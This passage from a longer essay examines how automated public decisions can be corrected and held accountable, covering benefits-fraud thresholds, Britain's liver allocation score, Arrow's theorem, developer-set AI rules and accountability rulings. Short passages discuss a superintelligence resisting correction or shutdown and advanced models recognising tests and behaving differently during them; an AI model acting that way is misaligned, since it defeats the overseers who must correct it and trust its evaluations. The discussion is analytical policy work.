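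Avoiding violence is a low standard for correcting smaller mistakes. Kuypers proposes extending Popper's test to other costs, because peaceful correction can still be slow and wasteful. An election in four years is little use to someone whose benefits stopped this morning. Even so, an election suggests what any correction requires. Voters have to find out what the government has done wrong, be able to object, and be able to remove it while its successor can still repair the damage. An automated public decision is correctable to the extent that it meets the same four conditions:

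1. Someone can notice the error.
2. Someone has standing to complain, meaning that a person with authority must consider the complaint.
3. Someone has the power to stop the error.
4. Someone can undo its effects.

People can correct an error only if all four conditions hold. If each condition held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, people would correct only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴).

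People need to be able to notice a system's errors in order to correct them. Eric Loomis appealed against a prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his risk score from COMPAS. He had standing, and the courts had the power to order a new sentence. But the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judges could check how it had weighed the facts. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided they received warnings about the tool's secrecy and limits. Judges can learn from these warnings that a score may be wrong, but they still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

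In some warehouses, software assigns the work and cuts the paid hours of people who fall behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry, these workers typically have no way to contest the software's decisions. A worker whose hours fall because of a faulty scanner may know exactly what went wrong. The company could correct the record and repay the lost wages, but it doesn't have to hear the worker's complaint.

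National parliaments in the European Union can object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to member states. If parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. Objections passed this threshold for the first time in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a proposal about the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it, not because the parliaments were right. The parliaments had noticed a problem and formally objected before the proposal took effect, but they had no power to stop it themselves.

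Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for murdering his baby daughter. Three years later, police discovered that his neighbour, John Christie, was a serial killer. Campaigners took up the case, Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965, and Evans received a royal pardon the following year. By then people could recognise the mistake, complain about it and stop the state from repeating it, but they could not undo the execution.

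### Could people take power back?

As the Evans case shows, humans also make mistakes they can't undo. Bentham's Bulldog uses this point to answer the objection that handing power to AI is irreversible. He notes that humans have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods, and so doubts that human power that might later pass to AI is safer than AI power that might later return to humans.

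People who hand power to a much more capable AI may need its cooperation to get it back. A human government that keeps power can still hand it over next year, unless it has banned AI rule forever or done permanent damage while it hesitated. This difference is a reason to wait when the evidence is uncertain and waiting is not itself dangerous.

He accepts part of this, and proposes a legal process similar to a constitutional convention for reversing an early handover. On Forethought's podcast, he also discussed whether a handover should stay reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. But Odysseus's crew untied him once the ship had passed the danger, and Andrea can have her key back tomorrow, whereas a permanent handover would never release the people it bound.

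Writing a right to retake power into a constitution is much easier than making that right usable. The law would first have to define who can vote. One route to handover that Bentham's Bulldog favours is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. If they also had equal votes in the convention, humans could retake power only if the digital minds agreed.

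People would also need a plan they all knew. Pettit criticises the old argument that because a despot depends on his subjects' obedience, they could bring him down just by refusing to obey. Each of them needs good reason to expect that the others will refuse too. Similarly, if nobody has ever practised using a clause, officials have little reason to think that others will follow it in a crisis.

Rost's requirement of periodic renewal would help, because the system's authority could end without anyone having to prove a fault (the section "How to divide the powers, and who controls the override" covers how powers lapse in practice). Legislators would still need information that the AI didn't control to decide whether to renew, and people who could take over the work if they decided not to. If a benefits agency has dismissed its caseworkers, suspending the software would stop payments to millions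 of people, and ministers will put up with a lot of errors to avoid that. While a handover is on trial, humans should also keep any irreversible decisions, because taking back power would not undo them.

All of this assumes that the AI won't defeat the process. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Rost sees three main ways a superintelligence could be corrigible. It might want to accept correction, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might not be capable enough to resist. But an AI that isn't capable enough to resist wouldn't be superintelligent, and nobody has shown how to design a system that capable so that it can't resist. If people rely on the AI wanting to accept correction, they are again relying on a master's good will.

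The Romans sometimes gave one man emergency powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus received them in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis, and resigned after sixteen days. His character no doubt helped, but other powerful Romans could also have punished him for staying on. People can similarly enforce a legal right to take back power from AI systems that they can still shut down and replace. With a superintelligence that could resist them, taking back power would depend on its consent, and people should decide whether the benefits justify that dependence before they hand over power.

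## Who sets the goals, and how a policy becomes a target

People can't call an output an error unless they know what the system was meant to do. A statute may require a benefits agency to pay people what they are entitled to, but a program needs something it can count, so somebody has to choose a target, a proxy for it, a time horizon, weights for different cases and a threshold. Agencies usually treat these choices as technical, though each choice favours some people over others.

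### The price of a wrongful flag

The hypothetical benefits agency has chosen overpayments as its target, and its proxy could pass on officials' mistakes, as DWP's can. The period over which it measures overpayments also matters. A cleaner with irregular shifts might receive £80 too much in March and £80 too little in April. The monthly records would show an overpaid claim, even though the two errors cancel out over the year. A model trained on those records will tend to flag people whose hours vary.

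The agency must also decide whether to count claims or pounds. If it counts claims, fifty overpayments of £20 matter fifty times as much as one of £1,000, although the public loses the same sum. If it counts pounds, investigators will spend more of their time on people with large awards, such as families with high rents.

The value of the threshold can be worked out exactly. Moving from setting B to the lower threshold, setting A, catches 600 more overpayments and wrongly flags 3,920 more people. Let m be the harm of missing an overpayment and w the harm of a wrongful flag. Setting A is better only if

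600m > 3,920w, which means w/m < 600/3,920 ≈ 0.15

So anyone who chooses setting A treats a wrongful flag as less than about 15% as bad as a missed overpayment. Compared with no screening, setting B catches 1,000 overpayments and wrongly flags 980 people, so it is worth using only if a wrongful flag is at most about as bad as a missed overpayment.

DWP saved roughly £700 for each flagged advance it refused. If the invented agency's overpayments were that size and money were all that mattered, A would make sense only if investigating an honest claimant did less than about £107 of harm. That may be true of a phone call, but not of a suspension that makes someone miss the rent, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know what happens after a flag. This calculation leaves out the cost of investigators, which counts against A, and any fraud that screening deters, which counts in its favour.

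It is hard to find anyone who made this choice in DWP's case. Parliament's rules of entitlement contain no such ratio, and the department's target for overpayments does not count people investigated without cause. A team that pursued only the target would choose A or an even lower threshold. In practice, staffing may determine the choice. A produces 6,500 investigations a year and B produces 1,980, so an agency with enough staff for 2,000 would end up with B even if nobody had considered the 15%. An agency could at least publish the ratio that its threshold implies and let a minister defend it.

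The choice gets harder when groups have different rates of overpayment. Suppose self-employed people are overpaid on 4% of claims and employees on 1%, and that in both groups the model catches 80% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. For every 10,000 claims from the self-employed, it flags 320 overpaid and 480 correct ones, so 60% of its flags are wrongful. For employees it flags 80 and 495, so 86% are wrongful. A flag on an employee is therefore much less reliable, even though the error rates are equal. To bring the employees' figure down to 60% while still catching 80 overpayments, the agency could wrongly flag only 120 correct claims, or 1.2%. A self-employed person with a correct claim would then be about four times as likely to be investigated as an employee with one. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved in 2016 and 2017 that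 no system can have both equal error rates and equally reliable scores unless the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. Technical staff can work out how each option would affect each group, but they have no technical basis for deciding which kind of equality the agency owes people.

### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

The same kinds of choice arise in organ transplantation, where someone can die because of a low score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, counted 781 people on the UK's liver waiting list in its 2024-25 report. Since 2018, a national program has ranked adults for livers from donors who died of a brain injury. These are about half of all donor livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. Doctors at the nearest transplant centre allocate the rest. Before 2018, all donor livers went to centres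 by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need.

The planners of the national liver allocation scheme considered three goals. A scheme based on need gives the liver to the sickest patient. One based on utility gives it to the patient who would live longest afterwards. One based on benefit compares how long each patient would live with and without the liver, and favours the patient with the largest difference. A working group recommended benefit in November 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's policy.

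The program uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how long the patient would live with the transplant and without it. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. People also chose to give about a tenth of these livers to patients with rarer conditions, whom the program ranks largely by waiting time.

The algorithm's designers counted only the first five years after a transplant because they had no data beyond that, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

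| | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
| Patient aged 65 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |

Over a lifetime the younger patient gains far more, but the five-year limit puts the older one first.

Researchers found a similar pattern among real patients when they modelled the scores of more than 1,800 people from the Edinburgh transplant unit's records. Without a transplant, predicted median survival was 263 days for patients aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, it was almost the same for both groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. The older group's median score was therefore nearly twice as high (1,317 against 706), although their disease was no more severe by standard measures. Since nearly everyone does well for five years after a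 transplant, the score mostly measures who will die soonest without one. The five-year limit therefore produced a ranking close to one based on need, although the planners had chosen to rank patients by benefit.

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group told the planners through official channels that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger people stood to gain, but the planners kept the cap. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that this gap then grew to 156 days, so the gap is four times larger, not the wait as the headline says. Sarah Meredith, who was 31, had been on the list for two years. She had learned of the score by accident, and when she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't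 understand.

Defenders of the scheme argue that it saved lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who include the scheme's designers, found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, while survival after a transplant did not get worse. The move from regional to national allocation happened at the same time and may account for part of the improvement. Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

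NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims, to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. A five-year limit serves the second aim much better than the first. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change in favour of one group would put another at a disadvantage. That is true, but the choice of five years also favours one group over another.

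The score also wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, probably because the designers had fitted separate models to two different sets of patients. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. Statisticians updated the model in October 2022, and the following May they removed the effect of one more variable, whether the patient was in hospital. They left the five-year limit in place. Everyone could agree that the cancer prediction was wrong, but changing the limit meant reopening the question of which patients should come first.

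That question came up again in a formal review in 2025. Seven patient groups asked the reviewers to look beyond five years, take quality of life into account and have the calculation independently checked, according to *NLOS Review* (2025) by PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The charity's response to the draft findings, PSC Support's *NLOS*, reports that the reviewers recommended a simpler score based on need, with allowance for quality of life, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, and an appeals process. The charity was worried about delay, because some changes that advisers had agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe appears to be one of the researchers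 who had published criticism of the score.

Ten years passed between the first objection and a recommendation that met it. The recommended goal, need, was one the working group had passed over in 2014.

A simple queue can disadvantage the young just as a trained model can. Until this month, British children waiting for a heart came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and they waited five times as long as adults. Families could at least read this rule and object to it. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the NHS announced a higher priority for children on 2 December, after pressure from doctors and families.

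### Leaving the means to machines

In Sætra's proposal for government by AI, people would set society's goals and machines would choose the means. The liver scheme divided the work in roughly this way, but with statisticians instead of machines. A committee set the goal of giving each liver to the patient who would gain most from it. The length of follow-up, seemingly a detail of method, determined whether younger or older patients came first.

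Sætra concedes that technical issues are also political and cites the philosopher Næss, who urged people to judge technical matters by their ultimate values. On this view, a society that leaves the means to AI is knowingly giving it some political power. An operator can also change the ends by changing the means, as ICE did when it removed one option from its detention software.

People could try to guard against unwanted policies by stating their goals more fully. A city that asked only for fewer road deaths might get lower speed limits, a ban on motorcycles or a tracking device in every car. Residents who care about privacy could add it to the list of goals. But to make the list complete, they would have to state how much privacy they would give up to save one life, and then do the same for noise, cost and travel time. Few people could do this before seeing actual proposals, because people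 often discover what they value by looking at what a policy would do.

Some goals are also easier to automate than others. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a program can add up years of life, but has no obvious way to handle the feeling that someone born with liver disease has a stronger claim to a transplant than someone who drank heavily. Nor does any committee want to set the penalty for drinking. Automation therefore favours utilitarian ethics, which judges a choice by the total good it does. Narayanan and colleagues don't reject utilitarian ethics, but think a society should adopt it through a democratic process, not because it is easy to compute.

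The division between ends and means works well when the options differ only in how well they serve an agreed goal. Once people have settled the time horizon, for example, the best statistical method is the one that predicts survival most accurately. When the options would leave different people worse off, the system should show the consequences of each and return the choice to people. The liver scheme's designers could have done this with fairly little extra work, since they had simulated several models before the launch and compared deaths and years of life. Breaking the results down by age for horizons of five years, ten years and a lifetime would have shown the committee who would gain or lose under each, although the longer horizons would have needed estimates in place of the missing data. Whoever decides which options to display would still have some influence over the result.

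### Adding up what citizens want

If citizens are to set the goals, someone has to combine millions of opinions into one set. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that one version of this task is impossible. Even a powerful AI that had learned what everybody wants could not do it.

Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, and each voter can rank all the options consistently. A rule takes these rankings and produces a consistent ranking for society. Arrow's theorem, in its standard modern form, states that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

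- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two, whatever they think of a third option.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.

The three goals for liver allocation are enough to show how majority voting gets into trouble. Imagine three equal groups of citizens with these rankings:

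| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Need | Benefit | Utility |
| Group 2 | Benefit | Utility | Need |
| Group 3 | Utility | Need | Benefit |

Two-thirds of people prefer need to benefit, two-thirds prefer benefit to utility, and two-thirds prefer utility to need. Whichever goal the country adopts, most people would prefer one of the others. If it votes on two goals and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

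More computing power can't get around the theorem, because there is no rule for the computer to run. But majority voting does not produce cycles if the options lie along a line, such as speed limits, and each voter likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem also applies only to rules based on rankings alone. A rule that takes account of how strongly people feel can escape it, but someone has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's. An AI that interviewed every citizen would still need a scale for this, and its designers would have to choose one.

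Arrow's result is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have computed the will of the people. Many workable decision methods remain, each with some defect, and citizens can reasonably ask who chose the one in use.

### From legislation to citizens' juries

Legislation has the best claim to bind everyone, since voters can remove the people who pass it. It is also slow and general. A parliament can't debate the threshold of every fraud model, but it can forbid certain goals, set limits on wrongful flags or require a minister to approve the trade-off between wrongful flags and missed fraud.

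Agencies can fill in the detail by publishing draft rules and inviting comments. UNOS, which has long run the US organ-matching system under contract, does this even for fairly narrow changes. Its *Further enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*, for example, proposes a team to review appeals on behalf of children, and lists what the change would not affect, including how patients rank for a liver. People with direct experience can catch mistakes by commenting, but organised groups comment more than isolated patients do. The British patient group's warning in 2015 also shows how little a comment may achieve if nobody has to answer it.

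Consultation can also come too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticizes many state leaders for going straight to how they will use AI. It recommends involving the public while leaders could still decide not to use it.

The allocation of kidneys in the United States went through a much longer public process, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the early 2000s, kidneys went largely to whoever had waited longest. In 2007 the planners proposed to rank patients by the years of life they would gain. Britain later chose much the same goal for livers, but the American plan counted years over a whole lifetime, so it would have moved kidneys towards the young. This time older patients objected. A second plan would have matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age,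 but federal officials warned that it could break the law against age discrimination.

The version that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of adult patients likely to live longest with one, and waiting time largely decides the rest. Waiting time now runs from the start of dialysis, which helps people whose doctors were slow to put them on the list, many of them Black. The compromise was expected to add fewer years of life than the 2007 plan, but it had survived objections from several sides, and patients could look up the short formula behind it.

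Narayanan and colleagues note that the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place. People who died in those years might have survived if an imperfect rule had been adopted sooner. But Britain, which launched its liver scheme within four years of choosing the goal, needed another seven to produce a plan for fixing it. An agency could try to get the benefits of both approaches by adopting a reasonable rule quickly and setting a date when it must reconsider the goal, using results for each affected group.

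Citizens' panels are quicker. In 2019, two juries with 36 members in total spent five days considering whether to accept less accurate AI systems in exchange for explanations of their decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported that the jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A national survey about AI in general would probably have missed this distinction.

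A jury of 36 people has no authority to bind a country, and its organisers choose the question and the experts. But it would suit the benefits agency's problem quite well. Jurors could hear from investigators and from people who had been investigated needlessly, then say whether they would accept about 6.5 more needless investigations to catch one more overpayment. A minister could adopt their answer or explain why not.

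### Rules that AI developers write

Many public bodies now use general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of organisations use for different tasks. Some of the goals are therefore built into the model before a public body adopts it, and the public has had a modest part in setting them.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules with broad support, about half of which overlapped with the rules the company had written itself. The model did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics, and showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

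The participants split into two groups, and most rules the groups disagreed on were left out. Keeping only the rules both groups accept avoids the cycles in the liver example, but it leaves the company to decide the contested questions, where public input would have mattered most.

The follow-up has been limited. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge examples of its models' behaviour, compared their views with its own rules and changed some of the rules. In both cases the company decided what to adopt. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, which its staff wrote after consulting outside experts.

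That constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, set an order of authority. The developer's rules come first, then the instructions of the organisation using the model, then the requests of the person typing. The organisation can change many of the defaults, and any it doesn't mention stay as the developer set them.

Suppose a council uses such a model to answer questions about benefits. Its instructions cover opening hours and eligibility rules, but not whether to mention a second benefit that a caller could claim, how strongly to encourage an appeal, or what to do if someone hints at undeclared work. The developer's defaults and whatever the model learned in training will shape how it handles each of these. Human advisers have habits too, but these vary from one adviser to another, and a council can train its own advisers. One company's defaults could affect callers to hundreds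 of councils, and might change with the next version of the model.

Some defaults protect the public from the organisation that operates the system. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, says that Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if the operator would rather it didn't, so that they can look elsewhere. A claimant may welcome this rule, but no parliament passed it, and Anthropic can revise it.

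In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fought over such limits. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) describes how a $200 million contract collapsed and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on unrelated work.

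Anthropic sued. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A separate, narrower case was then still before the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, 2026, *Judge*). In September, that court upheld the supply chain label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

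Each side can appeal to legitimacy. Congress and elected officials decide what the military may do, so the department can fairly object to a private company adding further restrictions. The company can reply that a government has no general right to a seller's help, and that lawmakers did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

The August ruling suggests that, in practice, the department can buy from another developer. This works only while a rival offers a comparable model on looser terms. If every leading developer imposed the same two limits, those limits would bind the military much as a statute does, though Congress would not have voted on them. Americans would have only existing law to protect them if all the developers dropped the limits. Congress could settle the matter by writing its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which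 would apply no matter which model the department bought.

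## Who answers for an automated decision

Even when people agree on a system's goals, they may not know whom to question when it treats them badly. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a benefits agency, must explain itself to the forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

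This definition is narrower than everyday usage. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless some forum examines the code and can question the agency about it. Consulting the public before a launch doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. An actor that faces no possible consequences is only passing on information, but the consequences needn't be legal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, can't punish anyone, yet they often get people compensation.

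Software can't take the actor's place because a forum can't make it bear the consequences of a bad answer, even if an AI agent can answer questions about a file it prepared. Switching the agent off may prevent further errors, but the public body that chose to use it still has to explain that choice.

### Where accountability breaks down

A forum can't judge conduct it knows nothing about, and companies that sell software to governments often keep secret how it works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) checks COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool in American courts, against Bovens's conditions. The formula is secret, but it is simple enough that anyone with statistical training could assess it if it were disclosed. No forum regularly requires the company or the courts that use COMPAS to justify the tool's errors, although several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such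 tools after criticism. Forcing the company to disclose the formula would solve much of the problem. Disclosure would help less with the most advanced AI models, since some can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Officials may be willing to explain a system but unable to. Pamuk points out that agencies often hire outside experts, frequently from the company that made the software, to interpret it for them. A parliamentary committee that questions the head of such an agency hears the company's account second-hand, from someone who can't check it.

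Courts have a different difficulty because they usually see one case at a time. From 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded it from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Each criminal court saw one person with one unexplained shortfall, and English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The pattern was much easier to see once about 550 people sued together, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

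### Three reasons for saying that nobody is responsible

Public organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they used AI. Many people work on a policy, and staff often leave before anyone sees the results, so an organisation's conduct can come from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". This is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it.

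In the British liver scheme, for example, a working group chose the goal, the algorithm's designers counted only five years of survival, and surgeons worked with the resulting offers. Probably none of them decided that younger patients should wait longer than older ones.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member of the group, or each person according to what they did. Holding the organisation to account works well for compensation, since a patient doesn't have to identify the statistician responsible, but taxpayers pay if a court fines a public body. Punishing any member is rarely fair outside small groups such as cabinets. Judging each person's contribution is the fairest method but the hardest, because the forum has to reconstruct who did what. Agencies could make this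 easier by recording who approved the time horizon, the proxy and the threshold before a system starts.

The forum can demand an answer before it has worked out who contributed what. NHS Blood and Transplant runs the liver scheme and can be asked to defend the five-year limit, whoever first suggested it. Public bodies choose to adopt systems and act on their outputs, so they remain answerable however many people helped.

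People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this would be wrong if the machine keeps learning from experience, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. This goes further than the problem of many hands, in which the responsible people exist but are hard to identify.

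In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to advise business owners. The following year journalists found it telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city's website warned that the chatbot might give incorrect or harmful information, so officials had foreseen this kind of error, even though nobody had written these answers and probably nobody could have predicted them word for word. Officials could fairly be asked why they kept the chatbot running after the journalists reported specific mistakes.

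AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* makes a similar reply with the example of lifts, which once had human operators. When lifts became automatic, liability for accidents moved to the manufacturer for a faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. Matthias could answer that lifts do what their designers intend, but learning machines may not. The example still shows that a society can decide in advance who will pay for harm, though not that whoever pays deserves blame.

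Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require blame, though. A minister may have to explain a failure, compensate the victims and perhaps resign without personally having done anything wrong. So even if Matthias is right that nobody is morally to blame for a particular output, a public body can still owe an explanation for it. The gap would be more serious in criminal law, where punishment normally depends on personal guilt.

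In other cases people find someone to blame too easily. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to a failure takes the blame for it, despite having had little power to prevent it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

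Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on misleading readings. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

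Britain's sub-postmasters couldn't inspect the code of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, yet the Post Office insisted the software was reliable and held them liable for the shortfalls it showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon's data, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the convictions. The Post Office had chosen the software and brought many of the prosecutions, so it bore far more responsibility than the people in its branches.

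Human review can make officials answer for decisions they had little chance to check. If a caseworker has two minutes to check each flagged claim and can't see why the program flagged it, an inquiry that looks only at the caseworker who signed off will miss whoever set the two-minute limit.

Insisting that operators remain answerable can let developers off lightly. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of the British Parliament, complains that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best placed to prevent the harm. An agency can answer to the public and still recover its costs from the supplier of a faulty product, unless it signed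 away that right. National governments are also large customers, and can refuse to buy systems whose makers won't explain them.

### Explaining one decision and justifying a whole system

Suppose the invented benefits agency chooses its lower threshold and flags a cleaner whose claim is correct. She needs to know that the program reacted to a mismatch between two earnings records, so she can show that her employer filed the wrong figure. But the mismatch wouldn't explain why the agency thinks it right to investigate 4,900 people with correct claims to catch 1,600 overpayments.

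Pamuk argues that accountability in a democracy depends mainly on what she calls system-level justifications. Officials should have to explain publicly why they set up a system, what it is designed to maximise, how they trained it, and who gains and loses from it, and defend these choices by appealing to values that citizens can dispute. In her view, compliance with existing law isn't enough, because a trained model finds new patterns and distributes advantages according to them, much as a new policy would.

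One of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", which the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department said it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students it identified. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Students received no evidence against them, and the department didn't explain how it used the AI.

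Pamuk considers the effects of different explanations. The department could tell a student which phrases to remove from her posts to avoid the same result. Other students would then know what not to write, which would discourage lawful speech and give the government more power over them. The department could instead publish the type of model and the phrases it weighs most heavily. If verses from the Quran were among them, people would suspect bias but might need experts to establish whether the model took account of context.

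A system-level justification would cover the choices behind the model. The department would have to say how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used as training examples, whether the tool affected some nationalities more than others, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to avoid missing one real sympathiser. People without technical training could argue about the answers.

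Technical openness did not produce such a justification in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county to report that a child may be in danger, a program scores the child's risk using records that include those from jails and from mental health and homelessness services. A call screener uses the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the screeners at work.

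Researchers still disagree about the results. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a county-commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found that the scores would have produced racial disparities if screeners had followed them more closely, and another critic argues that the tool discriminates against poor families. Pamuk objects that county officials never publicly defended their trade-offs to the families most affected, so the argument stayed among academics.

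Pamuk argues persuasively that publishing a model doesn't explain the aims behind it. But Allegheny's officials couldn't have settled the disagreement about race by defending their values, because it is partly about what the tool does, which takes experts to find out. System-level justification also works badly for people with little political power. Foreign students can't vote in American elections, and a government could openly defend a harsh visa policy and still be re-elected. Pamuk accepts that her approach needs an engaged public and some way to sanction officials, and that it supplements the courts. If the program has confused a student with someone else, she needs the evidence in her own case, however well the government has justified the policy.

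### What courts have required

People have mostly had to go to court to get explanations of automated decisions. Two of the main European rulings concern private companies, but the law they interpret, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also covers most public bodies.

In the Schufa case, a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor credit score. The applicant asked Schufa to explain the score and to delete some of the data. Schufa described its method only in general terms and, as National Law Review reports, argued that any decision was the bank's. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed, ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a score can itself be an automated decision. If the court had accepted Schufa's argument, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score and Schufa would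 have had no duty to say.

The ruling let the applicant seek an explanation from Schufa itself and challenge the score there, but it didn't provide a loan. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring. Under the CJEU's reasoning, a company that sells risk scores to a benefits agency could also owe claimants an explanation.

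In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court dealt with what an explanation must contain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already ruled that the company hadn't told her enough, so the remaining dispute was about what it must do to comply.

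The CJEU held that the customer, whose case concerned a phone contract, was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. That is close to the kind of explanation Pamuk criticises. If the company claims that the answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. She could rely on this standard in the Vienna court to insist on a proper answer. That court had asked the CJEU for guidance in February 2022, so she had waited three more years for the ruling.

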